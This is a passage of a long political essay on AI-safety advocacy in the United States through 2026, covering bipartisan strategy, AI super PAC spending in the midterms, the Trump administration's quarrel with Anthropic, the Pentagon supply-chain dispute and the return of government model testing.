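The readers also disagreed about how much allies need to have in common. One would be happy with anyone who wants to stop building AGI, whatever their reason. Another wanted some confidence that the shared interest would last, and suspected that many of the speakers were mainly annoyed that chatbots did not share their politics and might lose interest in regulation if that changed. This reader would rather trust religious leaders, who are more likely to have a settled belief in human dignity. A further worry was that nationalists might support an American ban but not the agreement with China needed to make it effective, since some of them want to leave the United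 Nations.

How much agreement an alliance needs probably depends on its purpose. Allies who want to block a bill only have to dislike it. The moratorium's opponents ranged from left-wing Democrats to Trump's populist supporters, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Allies who want to pass a licensing law have to agree on its text, and a treaty requires them to keep agreeing for decades, through several changes of government. The NatCon speakers would be useful allies for blocking a bill but doubtful ones for a treaty.

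Leicht has a different reason for distrusting the populist right. In *The Devil You Know*, an essay written before the midterms, he argues that members of Congress risk very little by proposing strict AI bills that have no chance of passing, and that they might behave differently if they had to govern. He also expects populists to understand the technology less well than the people they would replace.

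### Supporters inside both parties

An EA Forum contributor has recommended "bipartisanship rather than nonpartisanship". A nonpartisan movement asks its members to keep their politics private, while a bipartisan one has openly Democratic and openly Republican advocates, political staff and donors, as large companies and the crypto industry do. The argument is that politicians listen more readily to people who already side with them on other issues. Someone who has spent ten years working for Republican candidates can raise AI with a Republican senator as a colleague. Campaign work is also a common route to jobs in a new administration, and strict neutrality rules it out.

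Leicht asked why David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, attacked effective altruists so often when other critics of AI were much more hostile to technology. Part of his answer was that there were "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". If Sacks had mocked worries about children or jobs, he would have offended powerful Republicans, whereas nobody in his own party would defend the people worried about extinction. If Leicht is right, even a few Republicans committed to AI safety would make attacking the whole field politically riskier.

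The contributor admits that the community leans to one side, which is the main difficulty, and has no solution for it. Suppose an institute has 50 employees, of whom 40 support the Democrats, five the Republicans and five neither. If they all become openly partisan, a visiting Republican official will meet eight Democrats for every Republican. An outsider could have guessed at a similar imbalance before, but now it would be visible. So this approach requires recruiting Republicans before encouraging anyone to be more open, and an institute that rejects a candidate because of right-wing posts, as Resolution did with Ngo, makes that recruiting harder.

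Openly supporting a candidate can also harm the supporter's career. State legislators Alex Bores and Scott Wiener announced campaigns for Congress within two days of each other in autumn 2025. Bores had co-authored New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, and Wiener had written two such bills in California, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and SB 53, which became law. A LessWrong contributor gave Wiener $7,000, the legal maximum, and urged readers to donate to both men, but told anyone who might want a government job to read about the career risks first. Campaign donations are public, and a donation to a Democrat could count against an applicant under a Republican president. The contributor also warned that backing a challenger to a powerful incumbent could hurt a donor's career.

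Leicht would spread supporters across many organisations as well as both parties. In *The Flood* (July 2026), he predicts that employees of AI companies will soon have huge sums to give away, because their employers are about to sell shares to the public. Few existing groups could take the money, and he thinks those few share too many assumptions. A candidate on the unconventional right might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want nothing to do with a group tied to an AI company. Leicht argues that a bill can win 60 votes only if politicians of every kind can explain to their own voters why it is good.

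Leicht also thinks that concentrated money provokes opposition. When only two or three groups pay for AI safety, rivals can attack them by name and can often cancel out their spending with much less money. Supporters of a single large organisation argue that Democrats will drive any regulation of technology, and that no Democrat can win by defying unions, child safety groups and public opinion, so the field should commit to that coalition. Leicht takes this case seriously, but answers that money helps most in getting a politician interested and helps much less once the politician is in a hard-fought election.

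### Quiet bargains

Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias popularised the phrase "Secret Congress" in 2021. They noticed that Congress still passes important laws with votes from both parties, usually on subjects few people are watching. Once a president or the television news takes up a bill, helping to pass it gives the other side a victory. In December 2020, for example, Congress agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, as part of a large spending bill that Trump signed. Most voters never heard about it, although climate change was one of the most partisan subjects in the country.

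This resembles Baumgartner and Jones's account of quiet policymaking by experts. Leicht applied similar reasoning to the "tech right", the technology investors and executives around Trump. They bring talent and money to the Republican coalition but few votes, so they usually get their way unless voters are paying attention. He argued that they and the safety advocates were wrong to fight each other and should strike a deal. The industry would get federal preemption, a national law overriding many state laws on AI, and safety advocates would get national rules for the most powerful models. He thought the tech right at least understood the technology, and that its quarrel with the populists kept the Republicans divided enough for outsiders to have some influence.

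In June 2026, two members of Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, published a version of this bargain in a draft bill of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. The bill would have written the most ambitious state rules for powerful models into federal law, made them easier to enforce and funded the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

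Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. According to *The Flood*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group with ties to the election spending described below, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption without discussing what the draft would do for safety. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht liked the draft but gives a fair account of why the safety groups refused it. They believed that voters' growing interest in AI would bring a better offer later. They had also worked with unions, child safety campaigners and populists to defeat the moratorium, and few of these allies would trade state laws for rules about catastrophic risk. He doubts that the draft would have passed anyway. He worries about the next politician who cares about safety and has an unusual idea for a compromise, because that politician now has reason to expect hostile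 advertisements.

The election strengthened the safety groups' position in one respect, since the party more inclined to regulate technology companies will now control Congress. But a Democratic bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so some bargain is still necessary. Waiting is also risky if AI is improving quickly. After his victory, Wiener said he had hoped Congress would act decisively before the end of 2026, but that this no longer seemed likely.

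The main objection to quiet bargaining is that AI now attracts public attention. Leicht himself expected jobs, electricity prices and child safety to draw voters in. Transformer adds that years of private influence have made people on all sides suspicious of the field, as Ngo also complained in 2024. Private negotiation also favours those who already have access to officials, and AI companies have more access than any institute. It could still work for technical provisions that nobody campaigns about, such as a testing centre's budget, but is unlikely to work for preemption, which already features in television advertisements.

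### Election money in 2026

The midterms tested some of these ideas in practice, when two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national framework. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The nonprofit at its centre had received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) noted that Anthropic does not allow its gifts to be spent on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to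 the network. The restriction is weaker than it might seem, because a gift that pays for other work frees other donors' money for elections.

Both networks have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Citation Needed's *Networks* names Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, as the heads of Public First's two arms. Meta also set up a separate super PAC for each party. Some individuals also supported both sides. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to each of Public First's arms.

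Neither network divided its money equally between the parties. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $37.6 million of direct spending in 50 races. Half of it supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats and 22% opposed Democrats, almost entirely Bores. None of it opposed a Republican. At Public First, the Democratic arm accounted for about 70% of the two party arms' spending by 1 December. It had spent $18.49 million (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026), and the Republican arm had spent $7.88 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026).

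A single primary explains most of this lean towards the Democrats. Public First spent an estimated $13 million to $15 million on Bores. If all of it came through the Democratic arm, about $3.5 million to $5.5 million was left for all other Democratic races combined, which is less than the Republican arm spent.

These were among the most closely watched contests:

| Race | AI-related spending | Result | Reported by |
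|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million from Public First for Bores; over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him | Micah Lasher won and Bores came second | Stan |
| San Francisco House seat | Over $3 million from Public First's nonprofit for Wiener, a Democrat | Wiener won | Newsroom America |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future for Darline Graham, a Republican | Annie Andrews, a Democrat, won | Stan |
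| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, won | White |
| Alabama's 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Shomari Figures, a Democrat, won the general election | White |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won the general election | White |

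The figures come from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview.

### What the results can show

The Democrats did well across the country, and that alone could explain most of the table. Public First's side won with Democrats in San Francisco and Colorado and lost with a Republican in Alabama. Leading the Future lost with a Republican in South Carolina. Ricketts was the only exception. Nobody knows how each candidate would have done without the money, so its effect can't be measured from these results.

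Success rates are even less informative, because a group can achieve almost any rate by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway. By one count in CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported won their primaries. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, tested this on Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake claimed success in about 92% of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending before late October went to contested general elections.

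Bores lost to Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start and also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future could still present the defeat as a warning to other politicians, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that future candidates would be scared off. The result doesn't help Public First's case either, since it and its allies spent about $19 million on a candidate who lost. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote, celebrated by telling "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

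That remark should worry people in AI safety more than the defeat. Lasher treated the safety side as the political arm of a company, understandably, given where much of the money came from. A network that supports both parties can still look partisan if it seems to serve one corporation against another. Winga's concern about ammunition applies here too, because opponents of a safety bill can now point to Anthropic's donations without mentioning anyone's views on immigration.

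Leicht concluded that the New York contest had also frightened politicians away from AI, and that party leaders were encouraging members of Congress to take no position on it. Bores disagreed, telling The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both effects are possible, because voters can become more interested in a subject while politicians become more nervous about it. Either effect would make a quiet bargain harder to reach.

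Wiener's victory is the clearest success for people who wanted an AI safety advocate in Congress, although the money may not have decided it. He was already a prominent state senator. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reported that Pelosi, the former House Speaker who was giving up the seat, had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan. The LessWrong contributor had rated a donation to Wiener about 75% as valuable as one to Bores, mainly because nobody yet knew whether Pelosi would retire.

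Both men were running for seats that Democrats would have held anyway, so Wiener doesn't add to the party's numbers, but he may change what it does in Congress. He wants a powerful federal regulator, compulsory testing and audits, protection for whistleblowers and a way to shut systems down, and he hopes to join a select committee on AI if the Democrats create one. Pho (2026) points out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that a new member of Congress may have little power over any of this. Wiener, the safety movement's most successful candidate, also opposes broad preemption of state laws, the concession that Leicht would offer the industry in exchange for federal safety rules.

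## Whether AI governance sided with the Democrats, and what it cost

Ngo complains that AI governance sided with the Democrats and alienated Trump's movement. The first claim is about what people in the field did between 2021 and 2024, which is fairly well documented. The second is about why Republican officials turned against the field in 2025. The officials gave their reasons at the time, and several would have applied equally if the field had been full of Republicans.

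### People and money

In March 2021 Jason Matheny joined the Biden White House, where he held several senior posts until June 2022. He had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought in a CSET colleague, Benjamin Buchanan, under a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

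Almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump, and was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies about such arrangements in 2024. He argued that large AI companies were steering Biden's policy from the inside to shut out competitors. The links he described are real, but they don't establish the motive. The Examiner's main example is the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which Buchanan helped design and Anthropic later lobbied to keep. Many Republicans wanted that restriction too, and Trump's first administration had already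 begun cutting the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips. The newspaper acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that both presidents had used the same law to hire AI experts. Matheny had earlier run an intelligence research agency under Barack Obama and then Trump.

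The effective altruism movement's own surveys are a better guide to the politics of people in the field than donation figures are. About three-quarters of respondents place themselves on the left or centre-left, and only a few per cent on the right. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* adds up gifts by people who invested in one company, many of whom presumably had reasons to give that were unrelated to AI. One of these investors was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who put $500 million into Anthropic and gave $5.6 million to Biden's 2020 campaign. He later said he had given Republicans about as much through channels that hid his name.

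### The 2023 order and the bills alongside it

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its main safety provision required companies to tell the government when they trained a model above a certain size and to share the results of their safety tests. In December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had played a key part in drafting the order. Matheny had become RAND's president by then, and Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. This is the strongest evidence for Ngo's claim, because it connects the field's main funder to the most important federal AI policy of the period.

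In Congress, however, the two parties were working together on AI. Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley led the Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Altman asked for a licensing agency, and in September they published a joint plan that included such an agency. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate Democratic leader, worked with two Republicans and another Democrat to organise a series of forums on AI. In 2024 Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined a Democrat and an independent in proposing federal oversight of models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Obernolte and Lieu led a House task force with equal numbers from each party. None of this produced a law on the most powerful models, but a Republican could support such a law without breaking with the party.

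SB 1047, the California bill that Wiener wrote and the governor vetoed in 2024, came more directly from the field. Its sponsors were the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and the economic policy group Economic Security California Action. Astral Codex Ten recounts how a friend of Scott Alexander's explained AI risk to a state senator and learned months later that he had taken it seriously. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, says that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years through their work with him on getting more homes built.

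If that is right, work on housing seems to have helped the field find a legislator who would listen. That is awkward for people who favour restraint, since the July 2026 essay used zoning reform as its example of a cause that an expert on catastrophe should keep quiet about. But the housing work also gave the bill's opponents a story about who controlled the legislator.

The fight over SB 1047 did not follow party lines. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill, and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump the month before, supported it.

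The field's people and money leaned heavily towards the Democrats, and its biggest federal success came from a Democratic president. Its proposals in Congress still had Republican sponsors. "Sided with" suggests that the field chose between the parties, but people in it mostly took technical proposals to whoever was in office.

Some advocates think this was careless. One who spent those years lobbying Congress argues that the field should have insisted on sponsors from both parties for every bill it endorsed. An executive order has no sponsors. This advocate also thinks Biden's order wasn't worth it, because a company could have reported that its model looked dangerous and then released it anyway. Another advocate replied that the order made safety tests more visible inside companies, and that a company which has to report bad results has a reason to avoid them. A third thought the harm came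 from Biden adopting some of the field's proposals, which gave Republicans a reason to oppose ideas that had been fairly neutral, even though nobody had said anything partisan.

### What Republican officials objected to

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The complaint about left-wing ideas probably referred in part to the order's long passages on discrimination and civil rights, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, along with 77 of Biden's other executive actions. Most of those had nothing to do with effective altruism, so Trump may have needed no reason to cancel the order beyond Biden having signed it.

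Three days later Trump signed a replacement that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

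Officials also became angry with Anthropic. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in May 2025 that officials had complained at a White House meeting about the company's hiring of former Biden staff, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. Buchanan was by then an adviser to the company. Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans, but this did not seem to help. Fox News later drew attention to more of its staff with Democratic backgrounds, including former aides to Schumer and to Biden's 2020 campaign.

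The quarrel became public that October, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on why people should fear AI as well as welcome it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation, which he said was hurting start-ups.

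Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, came closer to Ngo's diagnosis. He shared one of Sacks's posts and argued that the EA and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence and credibility. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, also quotes him accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to use its influence in California to make laws for the whole country.

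Sacks denied targeting Anthropic. In remarks CryptoRank reproduces, he said the company had cast itself as "a foe of the Trump administration", and he listed examples. His examples and the complaints Albergotti reported make up most of the case against Anthropic.

| Complaint | Kind of act | Would silence on everything except AI policy have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 | Party endorsement by an individual | Yes |
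| Anthropic hired officials from the Biden administration | Party alignment through staff | No |
| Anthropic campaigned against a ban on state AI laws | Core political speech | No |
| Anthropic and Buchanan opposed Trump's policy on exporting chips | Core political speech | No |
| Amodei predicted that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years | Forecast about AI | No |

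Only the first complaint is about the kind of speech that Winga tells experts to avoid. It may have mattered more than a single complaint normally would, because officials who already thought of Amodei as a Harris supporter could read everything else as opposition to Trump. But Anthropic would still have fought the administration over state laws and chips if its leaders had been independents who kept quiet about party politics.

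Amodei replied in a blog post. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025), he pointed to federal contracts, Anthropic's support for Trump's AI action plan, the former Trump officials it had hired and its preference for a national standard, and he quoted Vance with approval. Reid Hoffman, an investor and major Democratic donor, was the most prominent outsider to defend Anthropic. Sacks immediately called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Hoffman's defence probably did Anthropic little good with the officials it was trying to reassure.

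In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought the two sides disagreed about the technology itself. Sacks saw steady improvement in a competitive market. Clark thought that AI might learn to improve itself, and that companies were growing systems they didn't fully understand. If Albergotti is right, a Republican with Clark's opinions would have had the same disagreement with Sacks, though perhaps with less hostility.

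Critics continued to use the Biden hires against Anthropic even after the company had entered a much more serious dispute. In a post of 1 March 2026, which MRC Free Speech America (2026) repeated with approval, Sacks linked the hires to Marc Andreessen's claim that Biden officials had intended to prevent AI start-ups from existing.

### The Pentagon dispute

This dispute was about limits that two administrations had accepted. Dean Ball, who drafted much of Trump's AI action plan as a White House adviser, explained the history to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Biden's Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic in June 2024 that restricted the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that find and kill people without human intervention. Trump's Pentagon expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept both restrictions. That autumn Emil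 Michael, an under secretary, decided the limits were too strict and tried to renegotiate them.

Trump's appointees therefore accepted the limits eight months after an election in which Amodei had endorsed Harris, and after Anthropic had hired several of Biden's officials. Party ties alone can't explain why the Pentagon later rejected the same terms, but they might help explain why it went further than ending the contract, which would have been a normal response to a disagreement over terms. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies under the influence of foreign states.

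A memo Amodei wrote to staff may have made things worse. In the memo, which leaked to The Information, he attacked OpenAI and gave what he considered the real reasons the administration disliked Anthropic. According to The Decoder, these included its support for regulation and its failure to donate to Trump or offer "dictator-style praise". Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute and that the memo spurred officials to carry out their threat, though the order of events makes it doubtful that the memo had this effect.

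| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth demands that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the notice by email; Amodei's memo leaks |
| 5 March | Amodei apologises for the memo |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

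The memo may have ended the search for a compromise, but it can't have caused the formal determination, which Hegseth had made the day before, according to the later court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the apology and the formal designation together, and noted that Amodei's original stand had won Anthropic many admirers and many new users.

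OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first moves against Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same uses, while Amodei dismissed its safeguards as theatre. The Pentagon's objection was to Anthropic itself if OpenAI's terms were as strict as Anthropic's, and to Anthropic's terms if OpenAI's were weaker. Michael's explanation falls between the two. He said he could not let a defence contractor design weapons with a model whose makers were "so wedded to their own policy preferences".

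Two courts have disagreed about the government's motive. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, whom Biden appointed, struck down one of Hegseth's two designations. She found that the government had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that a restricted model might shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but an earlier Republican president appointed the dissenter. Seventeen former officials from both parties asked the court in October to reconsider, warning of a threat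 to all defence contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop.

Even if Lin is right that the government punished speech, that speech was criticism of the government's views on military AI. Such criticism is core political speech, and the case for restraint leaves experts free to make it. Winga blamed the hostility towards Anthropic on experts who strayed into partisan politics. The endorsement and the memo give him some support, but the dispute began with a disagreement about AI, and as Lin understood it, the punishment did too.

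### Lobbying, regulation and China

Opposition to AI regulation was already growing before Trump returned to office. By 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were backing a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign in Washington. The lobbyists presented AI more as a business opportunity than an existential threat, and argued that strict safety rules would let China overtake America. Key lawmakers who had sounded alarmed a year earlier became more cautious about regulation. Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047 shows that the industry's arguments could appeal to leading Democrats, regardless of what Republicans thought of the field.

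Many Republicans also distrust regulation in general. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy in Trump's White House, said that international efforts to govern AI maintained an atmosphere of fear. Vance's warning in Paris about killing a new industry could apply to almost any new technology. An advocate who talked to Republican congressional staff in 2025 found that they were waiting to learn the administration's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk from AI. This doesn't sound like lasting contempt for the field, although staff may be more polite to a visitor than they are in private.

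Concern about China seems to be only part of the explanation. Sacks described China as the only country able to beat the United States at AI, and argued that different rules in every state would slow American companies down. But Anthropic also wanted to beat China, and asked for tighter chip controls than Trump supported. The administration chose to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, hoping to keep Chinese technology out of the region. If concern about China were the whole explanation, Anthropic's position should have earned the company some credit.

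These causes are probably enough to explain why the administration rejected compulsory testing in 2025. A president who wanted light regulation, listened to technology investors and had promised to undo Biden's work would have rejected it even if nobody from CSET had entered the White House. But these causes don't explain why officials complained about individual employees, or why Krishnan called the field an ally of the left. Party alignment seems to have affected whom the administration attacked more than which policies it chose.

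### The fight over state laws

Many Republicans opposed the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, even though it was part of Trump's main budget bill, which also contained much that they wanted. This suggests that they had not come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the ban failed. The House passed it before most opponents had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia and a prominent Trump supporter, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the ban. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to object. Cruz, who supported the ban, negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but the deal collapsed after the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and others protested to her office. The Senate then voted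 to remove the ban.

The 99 to 1 result overstates how much Republican senators disliked the ban. If every Democrat opposed it, four Republican votes were enough to defeat it. Once its supporters knew they had lost, they had little reason to vote for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Few of the ban's opponents on the right mentioned extinction. Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a former teacher, feared that the ban would undo a law protecting children. Governors defended the powers of their states, and some religious conservatives thought it blasphemous to build a mind greater than a human one.

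The vote therefore shows that many Republicans are willing to regulate AI, but not that they trust AI safety organisations. Those organisations did take part, however, and their association with a Democratic bill did not exclude them. Encode worked with a California Democrat in 2024 as one of the sponsors of SB 1047. A year later it could work with conservatives because it had something they wanted, and it joined a coalition of safety researchers, family-first conservatives, Nashville singers and mothers who had lost children against federal pre-emption.

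The administration kept trying, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Platformer reports that the following spring officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon their own bills on AI safety and transparency, which shows that not all Republicans agreed with the administration.

### The change of course in 2026

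Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, changed the administration's mind about testing. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies. In early May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine their models before release. Staff at the centre that had lost "safety" from its name a year earlier would examine them. Meanwhile, some officials were helping agencies use Mythos, and others were still trying to remove Anthropic's products from the government.

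A planned executive order would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Trump abandoned the signing on 21 May after calls from Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks had left his post in March but still had influence with Trump. Earlier that week, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had urged the president to go further and require powerful models to pass a test before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% favoured government safety tests before release. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but other polls also showed widespread worry.

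The field's reputation does not easily explain this episode. Anthropic supported the order, and so did OpenAI, whose president had given millions to Trump's cause. The opponents won because they could telephone the president, but their win did not last. Saunders notes in *AIPolitics 21* that the White House issued an order around the start of June. The order left testing voluntary and created no licences, reportedly because Sacks insisted on it.

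Within two weeks the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had shown the government a way around one model's safeguards. Sacks said that officials acted reluctantly, after Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the flaw was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. Ball, a former member of the administration, couldn't tell whether the government was persecuting Anthropic or was simply very worried about national security, so outsiders should be careful about treating the controls as evidence of party hostility.

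In the Trahan-Obernolte draft that Leicht described, a Republican backed federal rules for powerful models less than a year and a half after Trump repealed Biden's order. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, so Republicans are not solely responsible for the lack of a federal law in December 2026.

Several of the field's main critics also now have a smaller role in the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Sacks had stepped back from daily work, Krishnan was preparing to leave and influence was passing to a wider group of officials, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. But in August, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks called Amodei's vision for Anthropic "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

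The Democrats' victory in November gives the field friendlier committee chairs from January. It also brings back the temptation of 2023 to work only with Democrats, who were then in power and wanted to act. Trump still runs the agencies that would enforce a new law, and he can veto it. A bill with sponsors from only one party would be a foreseeable repeat of the mistake that the advocate who lobbied Congress described.

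### Who bore the cost

Anthropic was hurt the most. It says that the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before it sold shares to the public. But most AI safety organisations aren't companies with contracts to lose, so a small institute can't assume that it would have been hurt in the same way, or that it would have gained many customers by standing firm.

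Effective altruism lost access and reputation. Krishnan, Sacks and Hegseth all attacked it or the lobby around it, and its opponents could name the funder, the research centre and the officials. The damage spread to people who had done nothing partisan, much as the argument about shared credibility predicts. The loss of influence is hard to measure because nobody knows how much the movement would have had in a Trump administration if its members had voted differently.

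The idea that governments should test dangerous AI models fared better than the people associated with it. The federal government dropped a compulsory rule in January 2025 and adopted a voluntary one a little over sixteen months later, while Sacks was still attacking Anthropic and the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court. Some companies kept sharing models with the government between the two rules. The gap was long for such a fast-moving field, and the new rule is weaker than the old one. Still, officials who disliked the AI governance field came to accept one of its main proposals once they had seen what Mythos could do.

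### Whether more open political talk would have helped

Ngo blames the field's position partly on its failure to seek the truth a decade ago. Most events since 2021 give little support to the idea that speaking publicly about controversial subjects more often would have improved that position. Posts about immigration or race would not have given Biden's order a Republican sponsor or changed Sacks's views on regulation. The clearest examples of open political talk by someone in the field, Amodei's comments on Trump, made a bad relationship worse.

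Ngo could fairly answer that those comments all favoured the same political side. He wanted a field that welcomed right-wing opinions, and a few prominent conservatives might have prevented Krishnan from calling it an ally of the left. Anthropic tried something like this, though late. It hired people who had worked for Republicans, used lobbying firms from both sides and, in early 2026, appointed a senior official from Trump's first term to its board, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* reported. Hegseth issued his ultimatum soon afterwards. Conservatives who joined in 2019 might have had more effect than those who joined after the quarrel began, but their influence probably depends on whether Republican officials know and trust them, and they can earn that trust without posting about anything controversial.

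Clearer political thinking could have helped in one case, Biden's executive order on AI. By autumn 2023 polls already showed that Trump might well return to the White House, and it was obvious that he would cancel a Biden order. If the field had taken this seriously, it might have put more effort into the bills that had Republican sponsors. Taboos don't seem to have prevented this. Advocates who defended the order said that Congress was unlikely to do anything significant soon and that time was running out.

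## Whether AI would have divided the parties anyway

Ngo thinks AI safety would be in a better position if people in the field had been more honest about politics, while advocates of restraint think those people should have said less. Both assume that what the field says affects how the parties see AI. One person who replied to Ngo rejects that assumption and expects AI safety to become a partisan issue by 2028 whatever effective altruists and rationalists do.

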